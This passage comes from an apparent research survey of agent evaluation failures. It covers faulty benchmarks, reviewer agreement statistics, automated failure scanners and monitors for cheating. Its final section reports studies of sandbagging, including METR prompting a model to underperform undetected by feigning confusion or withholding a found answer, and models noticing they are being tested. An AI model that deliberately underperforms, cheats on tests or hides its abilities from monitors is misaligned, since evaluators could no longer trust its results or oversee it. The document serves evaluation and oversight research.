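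Small infrastructure problems are hard to detect from scores because scores vary from run to run anyway. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. If an evaluator gives the agents more memory and the score rises by three points, the increase could easily be chance. Transcripts can show whether any runs ran out of memory before the change.

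### Comparing the figures

Some of these results can be converted into a share of failures, or of the points that agents lost.

| Benchmark and agents | What the researchers found | Share of failures or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench Airline, 13 models | 25 of 50 tasks faulty | 62% of lost pass^5 points were on faulty tasks |
| CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 9 of 45 tasks faulty | 8 of 10 failures disappeared after correction |
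| Airline tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Generalist scaffold | 49% of runs ungraded | 19% of failures became passes |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% of 500 tasks faulty | Not reported |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of 731 tasks broken | Not reported |

The 62% is the share of all points lost on τ-Bench Airline that agents lost on the faulty half of the tasks. They lost 98.4 of every 100 possible points on that half and 60 of every 100 on the sound half. This share is an upper limit on the losses that the known faults caused, because agents would presumably have lost some of those points even on repaired tasks. The 19% is the Generalist's gain of 13 points divided by the 70 points it had lost.

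The same faults can explain a much larger share of a stronger agent's failures, because it fails fewer tasks overall. Suppose 15 of 100 tasks are impossible because of faulty grading. An agent that solves 20 tasks has 80 failures, and the faults explain at most 19% of them. An agent that solves 80 has only 20 failures, and the faults explain 75%. This may be why the share for CORE-Bench was so high. When its team created the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and the grading errors were much less noticeable. An evaluator therefore can't apply an older model's rate of spurious failure to a stronger model, even on the same benchmark.

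### Would better benchmarks be enough?

All the faults in the table are in the benchmark or the harness, so building these properly might seem better than reading transcripts afterwards.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee everything, and the history of SWE-bench gives some support for this. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests and unclear tasks from the original benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, but at least 16% of those turned out to be faulty. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation when it found that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

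The objection still has some merit. These benchmarks take their tasks from old software projects, whose developers wrote the tests to check one particular change. OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for evaluating models, and these may well have fewer faults. But CORE-Bench's developers checked every task by hand and still missed nine faults, some of which appeared only when a strong agent solved a task in an unexpected way. Failed attempts by strong agents are also among the best evidence of what to repair, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro relied partly on them.

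Repairs can also introduce new errors. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, a successor to the airline benchmark, with newer versions of its software. For four files of telecom runs, the new software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. Scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still reported them as normal results.

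Reading transcripts might not have exposed all of this either. Kapoor and colleagues used automated transcript review on the airline benchmark and found that one scaffold's prompt contained actual test tasks, but the Generalist's ungraded runs stayed on the leaderboard as failures until Liu reported them in September 2026. The saved records were also misleading, because the software carries out the correct actions itself to grade a run, and in 68% of 2,334 records it had added these to the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained a complete correct solution. A reviewer who trusted such a list might conclude that the grader had rejected a perfect run.

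Liu suggests that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded and label every recorded action with its source. Both take much less work than reading transcripts, and the first would have revealed the Generalist's problem immediately. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but as of early November they hadn't changed the archived records.

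## How well do human reviewers agree on why a run failed?

Most estimates of how often broken tasks cause failures depend on reviewers' judgement, and reviewers sometimes disagree. For example, OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro found different numbers of broken tasks, but the totals don't show how often the reviewers agreed about individual tasks. To measure agreement, researchers ask two or more people to label the same cases independently and then compare the labels.

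### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of runs that both reviewers give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two reviewers classify 100 failed runs as follows.

| | Reviewer B: capability | Reviewer B: spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: capability | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Reviewer A: spurious | 5 | 5 | 10 |
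| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs. But each reviewer calls 90% of the runs capability failures. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "capability" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs and "spurious" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82 runs by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

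where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the reviewers had used the two labels equally often and still agreed on 90 runs, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

The lower figure reflects a real problem. Each reviewer would report that 10% of the failures were spurious, but they agree on only five of the 15 runs that either considered spurious. An evaluator who wanted to repair those runs wouldn't know which to start with.

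Published kappas also differ widely even when raw agreement is high. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that fix security flaws, reports 90% raw agreement on whether a suspected hidden failure was real, with a kappa of 0.74. For one label in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), raw agreement was 94% but kappa was only 0.32. By a common convention, kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more reviewers by averaging agreement over every pair.

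### Three annotation studies

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through a command line. Its sample contains 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three scaffolds. For each run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two of four human annotators then independently read the whole transcript, checked the evidence and settled every label.

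Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, and was 0.83 for the root cause. It was highest for three points in time: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These values come from a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so two annotators who placed the decisive error at steps 7 and 8 would count as mostly agreeing.

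The sample leaves out many failures that matter to a safety evaluator. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs before annotation because they ended abnormally or never finished, mainly due to problems with the infrastructure or the harness. The kappa of 0.83 therefore doesn't measure how well people recognise the crashes that METR would call infrastructure bugs.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to find the critical step in each failed run, defined as the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. The annotators had practised on other runs, and they saw each run's outcome, what the grader had rejected, and suggested answers from three language models. They also recorded the phase of work in which the mistake occurred, such as planning or verification, and what it contradicted, such as the task instructions or an earlier event in the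 run. The table gives their agreement on each question as Fleiss' kappa.

| Question | 400 customer-service runs (average 29 steps) | 86 programming runs (average 120 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Which step was critical? | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| In which phase did the error occur? | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| What did the error contradict? | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The 0.67 is too favourable because Qi and colleagues calculated it after removing 24 of their 110 programming runs, in which no two annotators had chosen the same step. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on average, which implies that all three annotators agreed on about 43 of the original 110 runs and only two agreed on another 43. Dropping ambiguous runs is reasonable when building a benchmark, but an evaluator who wants to explain a model's failures has to include them.

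One of their customer-service runs shows how reviewers can agree on the step but not on the reason. A customer wanted a business-class upgrade for no more than $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same cabin for every flight in a reservation. It then spent much of the remaining conversation on payments that couldn't go through. The annotators chose step 25 over an earlier mistake, in which the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent had lost track of the policy, had misunderstood it, or could have applied it if prompted to check.

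The third study, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks. Ten graduate students in AI judged whether each run met the task's requirements. For the failures, they also marked the root-cause step, the error type (from a list of 12), and the step at which the agent noticed its mistake. For three of the agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs.

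Hu and colleagues report agreement of up to 98.6% and kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. The main text gives these figures in a sentence about finding root causes, but according to the appendix they only measure agreement on whether the agent had completed the task. Hu and colleagues don't report how well the annotators agreed on the root-cause step or the error type, although they could presumably have calculated this from the second annotator's labels.

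Their figures also show that kappa depends on the mix of successful and failed runs. Annotators agreed on 98.6% of runs by the agent OpenCUA-72B and 97.7% of those by Qwen3.5, but kappa was slightly lower for OpenCUA (0.86 against 0.88). OpenCUA succeeded less often, so annotators were more likely to agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement.

### Whether, where and why

Reviewers agree well on whether a run succeeded, at least when they have a list of requirements to check. How well they agree on where it went wrong depends heavily on their instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced AI engineers reviewed 289 runs without draft labels and could mark as many steps as they liked as causes of the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked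 56%.

This is far less agreement than Qi and colleagues found. Their annotators had to choose one step, had a rule for choosing it (the earliest responsible mistake), and saw the same suggestions. Any of these differences could have raised agreement. In and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. If one engineer expects the agent to search the web first and another thinks it can start by writing code, they will blame different steps, and both may have good reasons. *DoVer* (2025) describes another source of ambiguity. In the Who&When collection, where annotators initially disagreed in about 20% of cases, an agent may make several separate attempts at a task in one run, each with its own decisive error.

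Reviewers often agree even less on the reason for a failure. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 runs in which an agent had behaved unsafely. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67.3% of the time for how the agent had failed. The categories for how the agent failed are closer in meaning, so they are easier to confuse.

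Some studies are exceptions and report high agreement. Kappa for root causes was 0.83 in Zhao and colleagues' study, and the MAST annotators eventually reached 0.88. In *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), which examines failures in security testing, reviewers agreed almost as well on why a run failed as on where. Kappa was 0.73 for the phase in which the run went wrong and averaged 0.71 across the possible causes.

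Practice explains part of this agreement. MAST's annotators agreed far less at first, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports a kappa of 0.85 on research tasks only in the last of five rounds. Some of the improvement probably came from clearer definitions, but annotators can also learn to apply an arbitrary rule consistently. If they agreed to call every failure without an error message a capability failure, kappa could approach 1 even though they would misclassify every broken grader that fails silently. A new reviewer who has only the written definitions may also do worse than the final figure suggests.

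Longer transcripts seem to make every question harder. In Qi and colleagues' study, agreement on all three labels was lower for the programming runs, though length may not be the only reason, because code can be harder to judge than a conversation with a customer. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, their annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, and longer runs contained more. The agent later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't critical. A reviewer therefore has to decide which of several mistakes mattered, and the annotators found that difficult. Kappa was 0.54 for whether a step contained an error and 0.38 for whether the agent had repaired the error, continued to rely on it, or never used it again.

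### Agreement on spurious and capability failures

No published study appears to measure how well reviewers agree on whether a failed run is spurious or a capability failure. Evaluators who make this judgement are relying on evidence about related questions.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well human reviewers agree on why a run failed. Two people classified failures as agentic, non-agentic or mixed, depending on whether the agent, outside conditions or both were responsible. The second annotator couldn't see the first one's labels or any suggestions from a language model. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on 150 failures from GitHub and 0.79 on 80 failures described in research papers. In an early pilot, agreement across the labels was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

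This was probably easier than reading transcripts, because the researchers had already divided the material into single faults, and a GitHub discussion may include the programmers' own diagnosis and the fix that worked. The categories also differ from METR's. For example, a refusal would count as agentic here but usually as spurious under METR's scheme.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide evidence from actual transcripts. According to their appendix, two panels of three annotators each reviewed 182 failed runs and answered yes or no for 18 possible causes. (The main text instead mentions two annotators, 200 runs and 12 causes.) The overall kappa was 0.66, but agreement differed between causes that are often spurious:

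- "Environment block" passed the researchers' threshold of 0.5. It applies when something like a missing package or a blocked network stopped the agent and there was no reasonable way around it.
- "Specification–verification mismatch" didn't pass. It applies when the agent interpreted the instructions reasonably but the grader enforced a requirement they didn't mention. One panel used this label too freely when the instructions were vague.
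- "Premature termination" didn't pass either. It applies when the agent announces its next action and the run ends before it acts. One panel never used the label.

An environment block usually leaves an error message that both panels can see. To identify a mismatch, the panels have to decide what a competent reader would have understood from the instructions, which is harder to settle by pointing to a line in the transcript. Unfair graders caused many of the failures in the benchmark audits, so the reviewers' disagreement about this label is worrying.

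Reviewers can agree on a detailed cause and still disagree about whether it is spurious. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to create a shared folder. It tried to use sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues classify this as a false premise, since the error meant only that sudo was missing. The agent's files belonged to the administrator account, so it evidently had the rights it needed.

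One reviewer might call the failure spurious, because a standing line in the prompt about the agent's permissions would probably have prevented it and would do no harm on other tasks. Another might call it a capability failure, arguing that a model able to administer a computer should have checked its own permissions. Reading the transcript more carefully won't resolve this, because the reviewers disagree about what a general fix would achieve.

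Some sets of labels assume that the agent caused the failure. Hu and colleagues attribute every root cause to the agent's own decisions, including in the 12.7% of failures they label "budget exhaustion". An evaluator might instead conclude that the budget was too small. Even perfect agreement on that label wouldn't show whether the agent or the budget was at fault.

Reviewers seem to agree on whether a successful run was genuine. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators checked 200 web-browsing runs that the grader had passed, and agreed on 97.5% of them (kappa 0.95). This doesn't tell us much about agreement on failures, because calling a failure spurious requires predicting what the agent would have done under different conditions, while judging a success mainly requires checking what it did.

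### How reviewers can agree and be wrong

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for a shared source of error. Zhao and colleagues' annotators both started from the same draft. If the draft named a plausible but incorrect cause and both annotators accepted it, they would agree perfectly. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial suggestion anchoring.

Qi and colleagues checked for anchoring by comparing the final labels with the models' suggestions. The labeled critical step matched a given model's choice 53% to 77% of the time on the customer-service runs and 31% to 56% of the time on the programming runs. They point out that no single model consistently determined the result. But annotators may have picked whichever of the three suggestions seemed best, and the comparison can't show what they would have chosen without suggestions.

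Reviewers can agree closely without a model's draft labels. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), two people labelled errors in 100 runs without seeing a model's labels, and gave exactly the same set of labels to 97% of them. This figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so it would be less impressive if most runs had the same labels. A direct test of anchoring would give some annotators no draft and others a deliberately wrong one, then count how many in each group made the draft's mistake.

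Reviewers who know that a run failed may also mistake an ordinary decision for an obvious error. Zhao and colleagues labelled the decisive error in hindsight, then tested whether a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could recognise failures from only the beginning of each run. Even when given the task's main requirements, the model detected only 29% of the cases in which the agent had already passed the point of no return. The early signs may have been too subtle for the model, or the errors may be recognisable only to someone who knows how the run ended. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the researchers didn't give human reviewers the same test.

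Two reviewers who lack the necessary expertise can agree and both be wrong. Shi and colleagues found a mathematics task in which the automated judge rejected the correct answer in all 18 runs because its reference answer was wrong. Reviewers who couldn't do the mathematics would see that the agent's answer differed from the reference and would probably agree to record a capability failure, even though the grader was at fault.

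Reviewers may also agree because they misunderstand a question in the same way. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 online workers checked labels on conversations between agents. When two workers rated the same transcript, they agreed 68% of the time on one part of the survey and 76% on the other, with kappas of only 0.27 and 0.14. But one question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal at any point, and the workers consistently departed from the written definition by independently ignoring offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. A high kappa on that question would have shown only that the workers had made the same assumption.

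In other cases, reviewers name different causes and both are right. In the electricity meter example, one reviewer might blame the grader's unstated rule about decimal places and another the agent's error in the March total. If the form allows only one cause, they will appear to disagree, or they will agree because they followed a rule about which cause to prefer. *From Assistant to Agent* avoids this by letting annotators record several causes for each run. Their sets of causes overlapped by 80% on average, so allowing more than one cause doesn't have to make the labels unreliable.

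A better test of a label is whether the agent's chance of success falls at the step labelled as the decisive error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applied this test to 30 failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones. A careful human reader who didn't know the outcomes didn't flag the successful runs. But in the failed runs, most of the reader's labels were either too late, at steps where the chance of success had already fallen, or on mistakes that didn't change it. The size of the problem is uncertain because there were only one human reader and 30 failures. Still, a second reader with the same habits would have produced a high kappa without making the labels any more accurate.

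## How accurate are automated classifiers at explaining failures?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts needed 84 hours to label the 184 failed runs in Who&When, or almost half an hour per run. Most of those runs were short. Evaluators with thousands of longer transcripts can't read them all, so they use scanners, automated checks that search transcripts for a pattern using fixed rules or a language model. Scanners can detect some clearly defined behaviours very accurately, but they are much less reliable at finding the step where a run went wrong or explaining why.

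### Building and checking a scanner

The guide by Dubois and colleagues divides the work into seven steps and uses a scanner for refusals in security puzzles as its running example. Its contributors include the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had already used AI tools to find agents that cheated in its own tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

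The first step is to decide on a purpose, which here was to check whether something had made the scores invalid. The second is to collect the transcripts in a searchable database. The researchers gathered 1,247 transcripts from four models and removed runs that were empty or incomplete. Removing these runs makes sense in a study of refusals, but a search for every kind of spurious failure should keep the incomplete ones, since they will include many crashes.

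In the third step, exploring the transcripts, the researchers read some low-scoring runs and then searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models from different generations refuse in different ways and some refusals contain none of these words. The AI Security Institute's earlier keyword count of refusals could be too low for the same reason. Fixed rules work better for messages that hardly vary, such as "command not found".

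The fourth step turns the general question into signals that someone could observe in a transcript. "Why did the agent fail?" became a question about direct refusals and about agents that avoid the task by doing something else. In the fifth step, the researchers wrote instructions for a language model to put each transcript into one of four categories:

- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
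- Partial refusal: it shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The model read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the model sometimes kept solving the puzzle instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers made its role clearer. The guide also recommends asking for an explanation that cites specific messages before asking for the label, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

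The sixth step is to validate the scanner against human labels. The sample should be stratified to include successes and failures, every category, and cases where the scanner was unsure. It should also include runs the scanner didn't flag, so that reviewers can estimate how many cases it missed. On 400 transcripts, the refusal scanner chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of real refusals it found, was 0.998 out of 1. The guide lists both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so it isn't clear which one produced these results.

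These are excellent results, but a researcher on the project labelled the sample, and the guide mentions no second labeller. During validation, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up after claiming that the task was unsolvable or the environment was faulty, so they expanded "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable. The expanded category mixes agents that were right about a broken task with agents that gave up too soon or lacked the skill to continue, and a scanner could apply the label perfectly without separating them.

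The last step is to use the results, for instance to compare refusal rates between models or to choose which tasks to run again.

### Detecting one defined behaviour

Cheating was rare in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed that the agent had cheated in 14 of them. On a separate collection of known cheating by other models, the monitor caught 95% of cases.

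Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 14/27 or 52%. Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner flags, which was 95% on the known cases. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives about 0.67 for these figures.

METR couldn't measure recall on the new runs because its reviewers checked only the 27 that the monitor had flagged. If recall was 95% there too, the monitor missed about one case. But the 95% comes from examples people had already found, which may have been easier to spot than cheating that nobody has noticed.

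Accuracy, the share of all runs classified correctly, would hardly help in judging this monitor. With 13 false alarms and one missed case, its accuracy would have been about 96.4%, compared with about 96.1% for a monitor that never flagged anything.

The low precision didn't matter much to METR, since reading 27 transcripts is far less work than reading 385 and the reviewers could discard the false alarms. An evaluator who counted flags without checking them would include the false alarms in the count.

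Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT to test monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the real cases. If a monitor with that false-positive rate catches 85% of cases, and 20 of 1,000 runs contain the behaviour, it will flag 17 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only 26% of its flags will be correct. In the part of MALT that people reviewed, 62% of the runs show some behaviour of interest. If a behaviour were that common, the same monitor's precision would be about 97%. So evaluators can't assume that a monitor's precision on a dataset full of examples will hold in ordinary use.

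### Finding the decisive error

Who&When made it possible to test whether language models can find the step that caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step t* as

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

where Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τₜ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The definition also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early mistake decisive, because everything after it is put right as well. The annotators instead looked for the most serious mistakes, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

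Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the step where the mistake happened. They gave the model the whole transcript at once, had it go through the transcript step by step, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the mistake. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the exact step more than 14.2% of the time.

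Giving the model more than the transcript can improve accuracy. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes how AgentRx first turns tool specifications and company policies into rules that software can check, for example that the agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation. AgentRx checks each rule only where it applies and records the evidence for every violation. A language model then uses this record to choose the first error the agent couldn't recover from and one of nine categories for its cause. On 115 failed runs, this approach was more accurate than prompting alone, by 23.6 percentage points for locating the error and 22.9 for categorizing its cause.

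Newer models also do better without such help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on parts of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the longer runs, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 longer runs, so one more correct answer would raise a score by almost four points.

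When models try to identify the step where a run went wrong, they often choose one that is too late. In one Who&When run, the agent clicked on the wrong thing at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent many steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look more like errors than the click does. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. Its method, SOAP, gives each step an error score based on a language model's internal representation of it. SOAP then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on, using the model's attention patterns to estimate these dependencies.

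The table compares SOAP, using a small open model, with ErrorProbe, the best of the tested methods that prompt GPT-4o. The figures are the share of failures in which each method found the exact step.

| Failed runs | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 39% | 48% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 22% | 34% |
| CORRECT-Error | 60% | 62% |
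| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 27% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 28% | 23% |

Counting near misses as correct makes the results look better, but near misses can be too easy to achieve. In *DeFA* (2026), a method that examined one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When failures and came within three steps in about 60%. But in a nine-step run, always guessing the middle step would come within three steps of the error in seven of its nine possible positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends calculating the accuracy of always guessing the first, middle or last step, then subtracting the best of these scores from the method's accuracy.

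The labels can also be wrong. In Who&When, the annotators usually blamed an uninvolved agent for crashes caused by a content filter, so a scanner that correctly identified the filter would lose points.

Who&When Pro avoids some of this uncertainty by creating failures on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made its 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful ones and keeping only the cases that then failed. The position of the error is therefore known, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the inserted errors leave traces. For two of the agent systems, a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors from the words of one step at a time, so it couldn't have compared a false claim with an earlier step that contradicted it. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error, so a rule that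 picked the last step with any reasoning was 99.7% accurate.

Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When they added ordinary reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most nine points. The trained models had evidently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which wouldn't help with a normal failure.

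A second collection, AFTraj, contains both inserted errors and natural failures. The table shows how often four methods found the correct step.

| Method | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one step at a time | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal states | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

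The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied overall, but GPT-4.1 did far better on natural failures, the kind that evaluators need to explain. Part of the gap between inserted and natural errors may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures had inserted errors. On agentic tasks alone, the gap was smaller for both trained classifiers and could be due to chance.

These results also complicate a finding by Zheng, Wu and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small open models, and the classifiers located the decisive step much more often than the models did when prompted. For one Qwen model, accuracy on short runs rose from 14% to 48%. They conclude that the models' internal states contain information missing from their answers. That may be right, but a classifier trained on labelled steps can also learn patterns in the dataset that have little to do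 with understanding the failure.

### Naming the cause

Even when two language models agree on where a run went wrong, they often disagree about why. For *BenchTrace*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash independently annotated failures in text games, simulated households, shopping and travel planning. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six kinds of task. It was highest for shopping and lowest for a grid-navigation task and a set of text adventures, both of which had complicated lists of failure types.

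These figures may be too high because the researchers compared labels only where both models had marked a failure as important and placed it at roughly the same steps. Both models also started from the same rule-generated draft. A human expert then settled the conflicts. When GPT-4.1 was later given the same failures and told which steps to look at, it chose the final label 56% of the time.

GPT-4.1 was much more accurate, at 94%, when asked only whether an episode contained a failure worth addressing. But every episode in the final collection contains an annotated failure, so a program that always answered yes would apparently have scored 100%.

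Some automated judges do better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between human labels and the strongest of four judges. It also warns that "which agent was responsible?" can be the wrong question, because an agent may have behaved correctly given outdated information or a faulty checker.

Shi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge on a much larger set of 6,028 runs by frontier models on hard tasks. They first calibrated it on 182 failed runs that their two panels of annotators had labelled. For each run, the judge received the instructions, the grader's code and output, a reference solution and the transcript, and chose up to three of 12 possible causes. After 14 rounds of adjustment, its kappa with the human labels was 0.51, compared with 0.66 between the two panels, which Shi and colleagues treat as a ceiling for the judge.

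The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge's score depends on how the researchers merged the human labels. They counted a cause as present if an annotator on either panel had flagged it. Suppose each panel flags a cause in 20 of the 182 runs and they agree on 14, which gives a kappa of 0.66 and 26 cases in the merged labels. A judge that copied one panel exactly would find 20 of the 26, so its precision would be 100% but its recall would be only 77%, and it would appear to miss causes. If a cause had counted only when both panels flagged it, the same judge would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 70%, and would appear to report too many causes.

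Under this rule, a judge can also score above 0.66. In this example, the judge that copied one panel would have a kappa of 0.85 with the merged labels, because they include all of that panel's flags. The actual judge may therefore be further behind people than the gap between 0.51 and 0.66 suggests. It might also do worse on new runs, because the researchers adjusted and scored it on the same 182 runs.

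The judge's reliability passed the researchers' threshold of 0.5 for six of the 12 causes, including coding bugs, wrong factual answers and environment blocks such as missing packages. It fell below the threshold for time-outs and for agents that declared success without checking. A fixed rule can usually find time-outs in the log, so there is little reason to use a language model for them.

The judge's list of causes leaves out graders that enforce unstated requirements, which is the biggest gap for an evaluator interested in spurious failures. Shi and colleagues excluded this cause because the human panels couldn't agree on it reliably, so their results can't show how often it occurred in the 6,028 runs.

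The judge's labels can still point to differences worth investigating. It found environment blocks in 9.3% of GPT-5.4's runs in Terminus-2, a general-purpose scaffold, and in 3.5% of its runs in OpenAI's Codex. Because the model was the same, the scaffold probably explains much of the difference, unless blocks are easier for the judge to detect in one scaffold's transcripts.

### Deliberate underperformance

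A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is easy to mistake for inability, especially if the model imitates the errors of a weaker one. The mistake is especially serious in tests of dangerous capabilities, because the model may be hiding the ability that evaluators are looking for.

METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found none, so it created examples for its MALT dataset. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without getting caught, then had another model remove references to these instructions from Claude's reasoning. In one run, the agent planned to make reasoning errors and act confused so that it would seem less capable. In another, it had found the answer but kept investigating to avoid submitting it.

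The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.91 for sandbagging, compared with 0.96 for cheating. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen real case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless run. Monitors needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but seeing it made little difference for detecting cheating. Cheating usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, but the deliberate mistakes of a sandbagging agent can look the same as honest ones.

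MALT also includes 32 natural runs in which agents gave up with plenty of resources left. In one, the agent stopped after using about half its tokens because it couldn't reach the required accuracy. METR knew the task was possible because people and other models had done it, but a scanner given only the transcript would not have had that information. METR adds that giving up early isn't necessarily a sign of sandbagging.

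When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave it access to versions of the model with visible reasoning. METR ran a sandbagging monitor on 51 transcripts. The monitor flagged seven, all of which human reviewers judged to be false positives. If the model never sandbagged, any flag would be a false positive, so this result doesn't show that the monitor is useless. The same monitor had caught 79% of the artificial examples in MALT.

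But 51 transcripts can't rule out occasional sandbagging. If the model had sandbagged in 5% of its runs and the monitor caught 79% of cases, the monitor would still have had a 13% chance of catching none. Real sandbagging might also be much harder to detect than the artificial kind, in which the model often states its plan openly. METR called its evidence weak. It also relied on the model's scores, which were in line with earlier trends, and on OpenAI's statement that it hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

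To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do this fairly easily, and later models often write that they may be in a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a new frontier model had considered this possibility in almost all of its alignment tests. A model may voice this suspicion and still do its best, so the suspicion is not evidence of sandbagging. But evaluators can no longer assume that a model behaves normally because it hasn't recognised the test. Dubois and colleagues offer a scanner that looks for these suspicions and records whether they appear only in the model's reasoning, but it can't detect unwritten ones.

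### Does a model judge only move the problem?

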